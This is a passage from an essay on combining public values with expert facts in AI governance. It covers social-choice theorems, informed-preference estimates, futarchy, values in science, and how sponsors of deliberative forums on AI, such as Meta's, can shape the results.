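Both approve of the launch. Now the developer averages their beliefs, which gives a probability of 0.5, and their values, which gives −1 for attachment and −1 for no attachment:

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1

The combined rule rejects the feature that both of them want. A better estimate from experts would not change this, because the average value is −1 whether or not users become attached. Counting votes doesn't help either, because by their own values A should approve only if the probability is above 0.75, and B only if it is below 0.25. At least one of them will count as opposed whatever single figure the experts supply.

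Averaging is not the only method with this problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups that choose whatever has the highest expected value, and asked whether any procedure could meet four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
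- If all the members agree on a probability, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another one that is available.

They proved that only a dictatorial procedure can do this, in which the group adopts one member's beliefs and ignores everyone else's. The theorem covers procedures that must work whatever the members think, so a particular group may never run into the conflict, although A and B show that a little disagreement is enough to cause it.

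A sponsor that gets its probabilities from outside experts breaks the first condition, since the group's beliefs no longer come from its members. The guarantee in the fourth condition can still fail. If everyone wants the chatbot to refuse dose questions because everyone overestimates the error rate, the developer may overrule them all based on the experts' figure, which is the purpose of the design in that case.

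### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but not their reasons for it. He thought that a group loses little by giving up the fourth condition in cases like A and B's.

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbor that has modernized fast. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which would make life easier without changing their traditions. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people agree to it. Mongin argued that the organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build.

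Mongin argued that anyone deciding for a group needs reasons, and a bare preference is not a reason. The decision maker therefore has to look at why people want the bridge, and here their reasons conflict. He concluded that the organization has no answer until it finds a way to decide between the two sets of reasons, not that it should refuse to build.

Mongin showed that if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, standard decision theory allows infinitely many options on which they will agree for opposite reasons. A developer considers only a few options at a time, so it can't infer from this result how often such agreement will occur in practice.

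Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at +1, no duel at 0 and losing (and dying) at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects the duel to be worth at least 0.85 − (0.15 × 5) = +0.10 to him. They can't both be right about their chances, and they wouldn't fight if they had similar beliefs.

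Gilboa and colleagues therefore restricted the unanimity condition. Society must follow a shared judgment about two options only if everyone agrees on how likely each option's outcomes are. They proved that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its values are a weighted combination of its members' values. Averaging A's and B's numbers is therefore allowed, even though the result goes against what they both want. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions one person could have all the weight.

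The restricted rule deals with disagreements that happen to cancel out, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone shares. If every member of the public believes that 5% of the chatbot's dose answers are harmful, then any weighted average of their beliefs is also 5%, even if tests show 1%. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proposed a different restriction, under which unanimity counts only for beliefs that society can consider reasonable, so someone has to decide which beliefs are reasonable.

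The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested a test that the public could take part in. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* explains that people keep their own values but work out what they would want if each of the others were right about the facts. Their agreement counts only if they would still agree in each case. If B's 0.1 were correct, the feature would be worth 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 to A, so her agreement with B fails the test. The developer could find this out by asking a conditional question.

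Metschl points out that A may see no reason to argue from a figure she is convinced is false. She and B might also know that they disagree and still insist on the launch. Overruling them is harder to justify if nobody else is affected. The developer could let each user switch a memory feature on or off, so that A and B each act on their own beliefs, though at least one of them has badly misjudged the probability. The developer could not leave the choice to each user if the feature recorded bystanders.

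### When the experts disagree

The formula needs one probability for each outcome, but experts often give different ones. Averaging them can give the wrong probability, and Mongin described a case in which this happens even though all the experts give the same figure.

Suppose an urn contains 99 black balls and 1 white one. Two people take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private and putting it back. An organizer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning 0 or 2. Someone who drew the white ball will say 1%, because the total is even only if the other person drew it too. If both people say 1%, the average is 1%. But each of them would say this only after drawing the white ball, so the organizer can be certain that the total is 2, which is even.

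Two engineers could be in the same position if each had found half the evidence for a fault. Experts can remedy this by exchanging their evidence before they settle on numbers, as they do in a Group Delphi.

Another difficulty with averaging experts' estimates is that the result can depend on whether the developer averages them before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an update has a certain fault, and another thinks there is a 10% chance. A test then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the fault exists than if it doesn't. If both engineers revise their estimates correctly, they arrive at 90% and 50%, which average 70%. If the developer instead averages their original estimates to get 30%, then revises that figure using the same test result, it arrives at about 79%.

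Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, looked for rules that let a group maximize expected value and also update its beliefs consistently. He found that, under continuity and a minimal unanimity condition, the group must combine values by a weighted sum but probabilities by a kind of multiplication. For a yes-or-no question and two experts with equal weight, the developer multiplies their odds and takes the square root. The engineers' first odds are 1 and 1/9, which combine to 1/3, or a probability of 25%. The test multiplies these combined odds by nine, which gives 3, or 75%. If each engineer instead updates on the test first, their odds are 9 and 1, which also combine to 3. When a developer tests its chatbot repeatedly, the answer therefore no longer depends on when it consults the engineers.

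Experts may also prefer to give a range, such as 1% to 2%. The conflict with unanimity disappears when everyone accepts the same figure, but it can remain when everyone accepts the same range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the unanimity condition can then be incompatible with respecting everyone's values.

### Estimating what informed people would want

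All of these methods require people to express their values as numbers. A sponsor with only an ordinary poll can still try to estimate what respondents would have said if they had known more. Political scientists call the result "enlightened preferences", or an informed-preference estimate, and produce it as follows.

1. A survey asks for people's opinions, tests their knowledge with a quiz, and records their background, such as age, income and education.
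2. Researchers use regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to several others, to estimate how opinions vary with quiz scores among people of similar background. They can let the relationship differ between groups.
3. They replace everyone's quiz score with full marks, leave the rest unchanged, and calculate how each person would probably have answered.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that half the respondents to a poll on the dose rule are under 50 and half are 50 or older. Among the younger half, the share who say "allow" rises from 40% of those with no correct quiz answers to 70% of those with full marks. Among the older half, it rises from 30% to only 40%. The younger people get 60% of the quiz right on average and the older people 30%, so 58% of the younger half and 33% of the older half say "allow", or 45.5% overall. If everyone had full marks, the figures would be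 70% and 40%, or 55% overall, which is a majority in favor.

Unlike discarding everyone who fails the quiz, this method still counts older people as half of the result. It also preserves the disagreement between the two groups, which in this example grows from 25 points to 30 when both have the facts.

*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. Althaus concluded that political knowledge is so low and so unevenly spread that surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society. Other political scientists had argued that individuals' errors largely cancel out in a big enough sample. Althaus replied in a later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, that there was little direct evidence for this, and that the uneven spread of knowledge can give some groups'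 opinions more weight than they should have.

The main objection is that people who know more also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. Enthusiasts probably learn more about chatbots because they use them more. If they also say "allow" more often, the estimated effect of knowledge will partly reflect their enthusiasm. Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they asked about it, but they can't ask about every such difference. Teaching a skeptic the error rate will not turn her into an enthusiast, so the estimate may predict a change that better information would not produce.

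Experiments avoid this problem by giving facts to a random selection of people. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used both ordinary surveys and randomized experiments. He found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or falling and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, significantly influenced Americans' political judgments. He concluded that many people hold views they would not hold if they knew such facts. This supports the idea behind informed-preference estimates, but it doesn't show that a regression estimates the size of the effect correctly.

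Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge do not adequately capture the effect of these specific facts. A person may know how Congress works but not whether crime has risen or fallen. "Full knowledge" in an estimate therefore means only answering every question on a particular quiz correctly, and different questions could change the estimate of what an informed public would think.

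Full marks may also be rare, so the researchers would have to extrapolate from a few people. Before the 2025 forum on AI glasses, only 12% of the 319 participants knew what kind of data language models use. So at most 38 people could have answered all five questions correctly, and an estimate for all 319 would depend heavily on them. If hardly any of the 38 were over 65, the estimate for informed older people would be mostly guesswork.

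Nobody seems to have published an informed-preference estimate of opinion about AI. The Stanford forums would be a good place to try one because organizers could check it. They could use the pre-event survey to predict what participants would want if they answered every factual question correctly, then check whether those who learned the most moved toward the prediction. Discussion would also change some minds, so a mismatch would not prove the estimate wrong, but a prediction in the wrong direction would be evidence against it.

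### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators show through their trades which policies they expect to raise it. This would leave the public's factual beliefs out of the decision. A developer could use the same idea for the memory feature.

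1. The public, or people it elects, defines a score for users' well-being from 0 to 100 and decides how much attachment, privacy and usefulness count toward it.
2. The organizers open two markets. In the first, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay $1 for each point of the score a year later if the feature launches. If it doesn't launch, everyone gets their money back. The second market works the other way around.
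3. The asset trades at $62 in the first market and $58 in the second. Traders as a whole expect a higher score with the feature, so the developer launches it.
4. A year later an independent body measures the score. If it is 55, people who bought at $62 lose $7 and those who sold to them gain $7.

Speculative markets are attractive because people who know something have a reason to act on it, while those who are merely confident lose money. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) argued that democracies often fail to bring information together and that these markets do it very well, and he worked through 33 design issues. Like any design that takes its facts from outside the public, a market-based design can overrule a unanimous public, because voters may all want a policy that traders expect to fail.

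What the welfare score includes matters a great deal, because the market will favor a policy that raises the score by damaging something it leaves out. In a 2007 version of the proposal, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson allowed the definition of welfare to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, not just the results of those actions. Someone who thinks it is wrong to store conversations secretly could therefore ask for points to be deducted whenever a company does so, though the public would still have to agree on how many. Hanson also wanted the agencies that measure welfare to be independent and closely monitored, because anyone who could influence the measurement could profit from doing so.

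Prices can also reflect correlation rather than causation. Suppose traders expect the company to cancel the launch unless its next model turns out well. A good model would raise users' well-being with or without memory, so the asset in the first market would be expensive even if memory does nothing. The $4 difference would then arise because launches happen in good times, and it wouldn't be evidence that launching helps.

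A company that wants to launch could also buy the first asset to push up its price. Other traders can profit by selling it to the company, but only if enough of them have the money and know that the price is too high. The people who know most about an unreleased chatbot feature may work for the company.

A small trial in 2025 tested the betting half of the idea. Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains (shared digital ledgers), wanted to know whether markets would choose grant recipients better than its Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the markets and the council each picked five projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's own digital token. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets users had deposited on its blockchains. Traders used play money to forecast how much each project would raise that value within 84 days if it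 got a grant.

The projects that the markets chose had a larger increase, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one unusually successful project, which the council had ranked just below its cutoff. With five projects on each side, this result is very little evidence that markets choose better. The analysis also treats whether the grants caused the increase as a separate question, since a project that was already growing would have looked like a good bet with or without a grant.

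The forecasts seem to have been far too high. A reader who replied to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* put the predicted increase at about $239 million and the actual one at about $31 million. Markets can rank projects correctly even when all their forecasts are too high, but a developer deciding whether to launch needs to know whether the benefit is real. The same reader suspected that some of the increase came from price changes in the deposited assets, which would have raised the score without anyone depositing more.

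The trial produced an answer in under three months, which would suit a developer that replaces its models several times a year. But a score taken after 84 days might miss most of the effects of the memory feature that A hopes for and B fears, because people may take longer to become attached to a chatbot.

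## Whether facts and values can be separated at all

Even a measurement like the 84-day score in Optimism's trial involves a value judgment, because choosing the cutoff meant deciding which effects would count. Philosophers have argued that experts make such judgments throughout their work, and psychologists have found that people's moral views influence what they believe to be true. Both points complicate efforts to separate facts from values when the public is asked about AI. *Deliberative research as a tool to make value judgements* (2012) points out that deliberative designs assume a strong distinction between facts and values, although organizers make value judgments throughout their design and use.

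### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments while doing science, not only when they choose what to study. No hypothesis is ever completely proven, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

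Whether engineers accept the claim "this model is safe to release" can depend on how much risk of error they will tolerate. Suppose a developer counts a medical chatbot as safe if fewer than 1% of its answers contain a harmful error, and its engineers find 5 such errors in 1,000 answers. (All the numbers in this section's chatbot examples are invented.) The observed rate of 0.5% could be luck, since a chatbot with a true rate of 1% would do at least this well in about 7% of such tests. An engineer who accepts a 10% risk of passing a chatbot that is right at the limit will call this one safe. An engineer who follows the common 5% convention will say that the tests have not shown it to be safe. Rudner quotes a statistician who wrote that there is "nothing sacred" about such conventions.

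The starting assumption can matter even more. These engineers assumed the chatbot was unsafe until tests showed otherwise. If they had assumed it was safe instead, they would have passed it even with 12 errors, because a chatbot with a true rate of 1% makes 12 or more in about 30% of such tests. In *Understanding Risk*, the National Research Council committee noted that analysts usually begin by assuming an activity has no effect, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to restrict it. The committee also warned that how scientists frame a problem is not necessarily neutral. For example, studies of drunk driving that focus on drivers draw attention away from the design of cars and roads.

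One reply is that engineers should stop calling models "safe" and just report a probability. Suppose they put the chance that the model is unsafe at 4%, and let c be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. Releasing it is better if

0.04 × c < 0.96, which means c < 24.

A developer with a c of 10 would release the model and a regulator with a c of 50 would not, even if they agree about the 4%. The public could supply the value of c.

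Rudner anticipated this reply. Engineers who report 4% have accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 4%, and their evidence for that is incomplete too. For instance, they had to decide whether the test questions resembled what real patients ask, and when to stop testing. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who has revived Rudner's argument, agrees that probabilities can narrow the gap between evidence and a claim but never close it. In *The Rightful Place of Science* (2021), she adds that if scientists gave us only their evidence, we would have to learn to interpret it ourselves. Extreme caution isn't neutral either, because it ignores the harm of waiting too long. A patient who lives far from a pharmacy might take a wrong dose while the engineers run another year of tests.

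Rudner and Douglas seem right that some judgment always remains, but it does not always affect the decision. Suppose that different assumptions about real patients put the chance that the model is unsafe anywhere from 3% to 6%. The highest c that supports a release is then about 32 at 3% and 16 at 6%. Across that range, the developer would still release the model and the regulator would still hold it back. Only people whose c lies between 16 and 32 need to know which assumptions the engineers preferred. If the engineers publish the range and explain what produces it, those people can examine the assumptions. Rudner similarly thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

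Douglas also keeps the basic distinction between facts and values. She says that wanting the world to be a certain way is not a good argument that it is that way. In her view, values may influence how much evidence scientists demand, but they do not count as evidence themselves. For example, an engineer who fears poisonings may ask for more tests, but she may not report more errors than she found.

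This objection is strongest against designs in which experts deliver a verdict. If a science court ruled that a model was safe, or an automated fact-checker marked that claim as "true", participants would receive someone else's value judgment as a fact. The objection is much weaker against a briefing that gives a figure such as "5 harmful errors in 1,000 answers". It is also much weaker against a conditional question, because people only have to suppose an error rate, and nobody has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

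### Words that describe and judge

Somebody has to decide what "harmful" means before engineers can count harmful errors. The word both describes an answer and criticizes it, as do "biased" and "manipulative". The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such words to argue against a strict division between facts and values. In his view, people can't apply a word like "cruel" sensibly to new cases unless they understand the moral outlook behind it, so nobody can extract a purely factual meaning from it.

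In *Fact and Value*, Dupré gives the example of the word "violent". A sociologist can define a violent country by its murder rate, but parents who hear that their son is a violent little boy will take it as a criticism. If a psychologist told them instead that he scored 84 on an assertiveness scale, they would have a precise number but would not know whether to worry. Dupré thinks evaluative words are useful because they give people reasons to act, and that a technical substitute is useful only if it captures what people cared about in the original word.

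A developer can still split such a word into a part that engineers measure and a part that people argue about. Suppose engineers review 1,000 replies to users who want to cancel a chatbot subscription, before and after an update. Each reply appears in at most one row.

| What the chatbot did | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely said the user would lose their photos | 20 | 10 |
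| Said it would miss the user | 90 | 150 |
| Offered a discount | 240 | 190 |

People can agree on these counts but disagree about which rows are manipulation. For someone who objects only to lies, the share of manipulative replies fell from 2% to 1%. For someone who also objects to emotional appeals, the share rose from 11% to 16%. For someone who objects to all three, it was 35% both times.

"The update made the chatbot more manipulative" is therefore what Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a mixed claim. This is a claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term depends on a value judgment. One of her examples comes from research finding that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not how they feel emotionally. Whether economic growth improves well-being then depends on which of the two counts as well-being.

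Researchers can reword a mixed claim as a conditional one, an approach that Alexandrova traces to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. They could write, for example, "If emotional appeals count as manipulation, manipulative replies rose from 11% to 16%." Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to report, because there are too many to report them all. She also points out that value judgments keep coming up during the research. For instance, researchers may have to decide whether "I'll miss you" counts if the user asked the chatbot to act like a friend, or whether "most people regret canceling" is a lie or an exaggeration.

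Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that the conditional wording at least keeps the choice visible, so nobody mistakes one definition of manipulation for a scientific discovery. He also suggests that researchers could say how many people accept each definition. In the example, the developer could publish the three rows along with a survey of which ones people consider manipulative. This would show whether there were enough borderline replies to matter, though it would not resolve every one of them.

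Alexandrova proposes three rules of her own. Researchers should state the value judgments in their definitions, check whether a finding holds on all the competing definitions, and, if it doesn't, let people deliberate about which definition to use. If the update in the example had reduced all three kinds of reply, everyone could have called it an improvement without agreeing on what manipulation is. When a finding depends on the definition, she recommends deliberative polls that bring together researchers, the officials who will use the results and the people those results will affect. Her precedent is a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure national well-being. It produced a measure that included both feelings, such as happiness, and outcomes, such as life expectancy. She admits that her polls would be expensive and might not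 work.

Putnam's argument may well mean that no amount of splitting will separate facts from values completely. But a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Pharmacists, for example, need to know which doses are for children, even though there is no exact age at which a child becomes an adult.

If a developer ignores the problem, it can get someone's preference backwards. Suppose 10 in 1,000 answers about doses contain an error that the engineers call harmful. Two of these would put someone in the hospital, and the other eight would cause a day of nausea. A woman thinks a hospital stay cancels out 210 useful answers and a day of nausea cancels out 10. For her, answering is worth

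990 − (2 × 210) − (8 × 10) = +490,

so she should want the chatbot to answer. But if the developer asks how many useful answers one "harmful error" cancels out, she may picture a hospital and say 210. The developer combines this with the engineers' 10 errors, gets 990 − 2,100 = −1,110, and concludes that she wants the chatbot to refuse. Neither she nor the engineers made a mistake, but they used the same word for different things.

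Formulas that combine expert estimates with public values can therefore go wrong unless both groups use the same definition. Votes on general principles have a different weakness, because almost everyone will vote against a "manipulative" AI while picturing different rows of the table. Conditional questions avoid most of these problems if they describe what happens ("two people go to the hospital") instead of using the disputed word. Processes that alternate between analysis and deliberation probably work best, because participants can look at real replies, change the definition and ask the engineers to count again.

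### When moral views change factual beliefs

Even with clear definitions, a false belief may stem from a person's values, so the organizers may not be able to correct it separately. A man who says that 5% of the chatbot's answers contain harmful errors may believe this because he thinks machines should not give medical advice. Liu and Ditto (2013) argued in *What Dilemma?* that people often deal with moral conflicts this way, adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of whether the act is right in itself.

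In one study, 1,567 visitors to a psychology website answered questions about capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and teaching students to use condoms. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, people rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they felt each practice was wrong even if it worked, then estimated its costs and benefits. On all four issues, those who objected more strongly expected fewer benefits and higher costs. For instance, people who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease tended to think condoms were less effective.

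Liu and Ditto found the same pattern in the footbridge dilemma. Compared with people who believed it was acceptable to push the man, those who believed it was wrong thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more pain.

Causation could also run the other way in these correlations. Someone may oppose the death penalty because she thinks it doesn't deter murder, which is a sensible way to form a moral view. Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) note that in any rational model, beliefs influence values, not the reverse. Respondents were asked to suppose that the practice worked, but they may not have done so, since people often reject stated facts.

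Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they measured people's views on capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing either that it was right in itself or that it was wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, report that the essays changed both people's moral views and their factual beliefs. Those who read that the death penalty was wrong came to think it was more likely to kill innocent people and less likely to prevent crime.

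This is better evidence than the survey because the researchers controlled which moral argument people read. But the result has another possible explanation, since an essay against the death penalty might remind readers of wrongful convictions they had already heard about. Liu and colleagues also give the direction of the change but not its size, so it's hard to know how much it would matter in a poll. The survey's participants were visitors to a website about morality, and they answered questions about some of the most divisive issues in American politics, while many people probably have weaker moral views about chatbots.

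The German survey of 71 statements about AI gives some reason to think facts and values can be separated, because the public's ratings of likelihood and value were almost unrelated. Respondents rated whether things would happen, not what effects they would have, so the result doesn't contradict Liu and Ditto. But it suggests that disliking an AI development need not change whether people expect it.

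Researchers on cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit the values of one's group, have reached conclusions similar to Liu and Ditto's. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* endorsed their studies as support for the general idea but did not replicate them. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto later added a social element in *What is right is right*. They propose that an issue first takes on moral significance, people then construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral views, and socialization reinforces the result. If they are right, a developer who asks the public about a new AI feature may get more accurate answers before the feature becomes a political cause.

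Moral judgments can also affect beliefs about blame. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment about a young man who has a car accident while speeding home. People considered him more responsible for causing it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. People also tend to see a side effect as more intentional when it is harmful. This matters for a word like "manipulative", which many people would apply only to deliberate behavior. Participants who dislike what a chatbot did may be quicker to conclude that its developer intended it.

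Asking people to set their morals aside may not help, because some do not think they should. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support. For example, a person may feel obliged to believe that a friend is innocent of a crime. A parent might similarly feel obliged to assume the worst about a chatbot her child uses.

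The best reply is that Liu and Ditto had to separate facts from values to make their discovery. They asked one question about whether an act was wrong even if it worked and others about whether it worked, then compared the answers. A developer can do the same with the man by asking whether he would let a chatbot answer if it never made harmful errors. If he would, his objection may rest on his belief about the error rate, and correcting that belief could change his mind.

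Informed-preference estimates assume that knowledge changes preferences, so they are especially unreliable when people's values shape what they believe. If 100 people believe the 5% error rate and want the chatbot to refuse, but 40 of them believe it because they already object to medical chatbots, correct information may change at most 60 answers, and a regression could easily predict more. Showing the true error rate to a random half of respondents avoids this problem, regardless of why people hold their beliefs.

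Leaving the factual questions to experts also helps, but experts have moral views too. Liu and Ditto found that people with strong moral convictions who considered themselves well informed were more likely to use facts in this way. A sponsor therefore has good reason to choose experts who disagree about AI and have them question one another, as in a Group Delphi.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

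The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a division of labor in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out the means. This doesn't require a perfect separation of facts from values, since people can say what they want without knowing how a chatbot works. Citizens could also set the standard of evidence by saying how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one.

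Alexandrova objects to a strict division between scientists who handle facts and others who handle values, because she thinks it wastes what scientists learn about values by studying facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. Similarly, a researcher who had interviewed lonely users might understand why "I'll miss you" is worse than it looks. Peters answers that citizens or their representatives would be doing their job badly if they ignored such knowledge. That seems right, so experts should be able to advise on aims as long as they don't have the final say.

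The division works less well when people object to the means. Someone who thinks machines should never give medical advice won't see a chatbot as a neutral way to improve access to health care, however few mistakes it makes. If citizens could choose only the aims, experts might recommend the chatbot as the best way to achieve them without ever hearing this objection. Citizens therefore also need a way to rule out particular means before experts compare the rest.

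Experts who advise only on means can also introduce an aim without saying so. Dupré's example is the economists' term "Pareto optimal", which describes any arrangement in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If one man owned everything in the world and enjoyed owning all of it, that would be Pareto optimal, because giving a crust of bread to a starving child would reduce his pleasure. An assembly that hears an economist call a rule for chatbots "optimal" should ask who gains and who loses from the rule before treating the word as a recommendation.

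## Who controls the facts

An assembly can ask an economist about who gains from an "optimal" rule only if someone has invited one. Someone also chooses the facts that participants hear. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that the information participants receive influences their opinions more than anything else in the process. A company that sponsors a forum on AI may help choose that information.

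### Moving a result without a false statement

A sponsor does not have to lie to get a different answer. In the dose example, at least six choices could change the result even if every statement that participants hear is true. (The numbers in the dose examples are invented.)

The sponsor can shape the discussion through its choice of question. People can say no when asked "Should the chatbot answer questions about medicine doses?" but not when asked "How should the chatbot answer them?" For the 2025 forum on AI agents, Meta lists two guiding questions, "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Participants still expressed caution about some uses, but someone who mainly wanted to talk about what agents should never do would have had to raise the subject herself.

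The list of proposals can also change the result. Suppose 40 of 100 participants want the chatbot to refuse questions about doses, 35 want it to pass those questions to a nurse, and 25 want it to answer them. The organizers leave out the nurse option, and 30 of the 35 who preferred it would rather have an answer than a refusal. Answering then wins by 55 to 45, even though it had the least support when all three options were listed.

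Organizers also choose the arguments for and against each proposal. At an error rate of 1%, a chatbot's answer is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49 to the woman who thinks one harmful error cancels out 50 useful answers. If the briefing compares the chatbot with health websites, where 3% of answers contain a harmful error and an answer is worth 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53 to her, she will want the chatbot to answer. If the briefing instead compares it with a pharmacists' phone line, where the rate is 0.1% and an answer is worth about +0.95 to her, she will want the chatbot to give people the phone number. Both comparisons are accurate, and a short briefing may have room for only one.

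Experts can tilt a discussion by how long they speak. At a 2007 citizens' summit on climate change in England, according to Roberts and colleagues, the government's speaker had 20 minutes, speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had 5, and nobody presented an opposing argument.

A fact-checking tool can make only accurate corrections and still favor one side. Suppose participants discussing a chatbot make ten false claims that exaggerate its dangers and ten that exaggerate its safety. The tool corrects eight of the claims about danger but only two of the claims about safety, perhaps because it searches mainly the developer's documents. Most of the remaining mistakes now make the chatbot look safer than it is. A chatbot that answers participants only from the briefing has the same gaps as the briefing.

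Finally, the facts can change after the organizers finish the briefing. A briefing in March might accurately report that the current model has an error rate of 1% in tests, and the developer might then release a model with a rate of 2% in May. In the earlier table of conditional answers, support for answering was 55% at 1% but only 40% at 2%. A developer knows its own release schedule, so it could choose a convenient date. Timing can also matter when nobody plans it, as when the incidents of 2026 came too late for the forum on agents.

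### Who made these choices in the AI forums

Chang and colleagues report that Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum on chatbots, and that all four have many Meta users. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that was invited to observe the event, reports that Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford researchers set the topics together. The information pack was 50 pages long, and the expert panel had six members.

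The 38 proposals came under 12 headings, such as whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether they should use people's past conversations. All 12 concern how chatbots behave or how people may use them. None covers whether a company should release a chatbot at all, or what it owes to someone the chatbot harms. These may have been sensible limits for a weekend, but they meant participants could not give the sponsor their views on either question.

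The advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials also provided many of the experts. This saves time, because people who know the subject can do both jobs. But if the committee overlooked a problem in the briefing, the experts it suggested might also overlook it when answering participants' questions.

According to NBC News Clone's *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News report, Meta and Stanford did not name the committee's members or the experts they chose. Meta had a commercial interest in the subject because, as the article also notes, it had already built chatbots into its apps. Without the members' names and employers, readers cannot tell whether the committee included anyone who would have argued against Meta's plans.

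Other critics have focused on the agenda. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examined the purpose, design and results of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that even governments are rarely neutral and ready to accept whatever citizens propose, so they limit the discussion before anyone has chosen the experts or the participants. She thinks the choice of agenda raises the question of who ultimately has power and how they want to use it.

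Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, responded to a related criticism, that the company had not committed in advance to acting on the results in any way. Rose called this a fair question, said a company was a new actor in this field, and found it understandable that people wanted proof Meta would use what it learned. Rose also argued that more diverse input could only improve Meta's products. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Malkin's point, because diverse participants can still be choosing from a list the company helped write.

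The industry-wide forum of 2025 was more open about who checked its materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names those who vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy: two nonprofits (the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology) and academics from two institutions in India. Some of the people involved then served as expert panelists.

However, the Collective Intelligence Project had a role in the forum itself. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes it as an adviser to the group of companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a partnership with the forum and says that the organization joined Stanford and the six companies in convening people. It may still have vetted the briefing strictly, but an organization that helps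 run an event has a reason to want it to go smoothly that an outside critic would not have.

The forum's announcement also lists its expected benefits: improving "product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents, building trust and legitimacy with users, and strengthening relations across the industry. Companies seeking product market fit have a good reason to want accurate answers, since they would lose money by building agents that people do not want. The aim of building trust is more worrying, because a briefing that dwelt on the ways agents fail might make users trust them less.

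Public bodies can steer forums too. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two citizens' panels, one on virtual worlds that the European Commission organized in 2023 and one on AI that Belgium organized in 2024 during its presidency of the EU Council. Both panels introduced participants to the technology with displays like those at a trade show. Petit and Oleart argue that the framing and procedure led participants to support the existing EU policy of more investment in new technology and more partnerships with private firms. In their view, large technology companies had already shaped that policy by lobbying.

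They concede agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself. They observed the panels but had no comparison panel with a different framing, so the participants might have favored investment anyway. But the case suggests moving a forum from a company to a government would not necessarily make it independent.

### Why did people come to like AI more?

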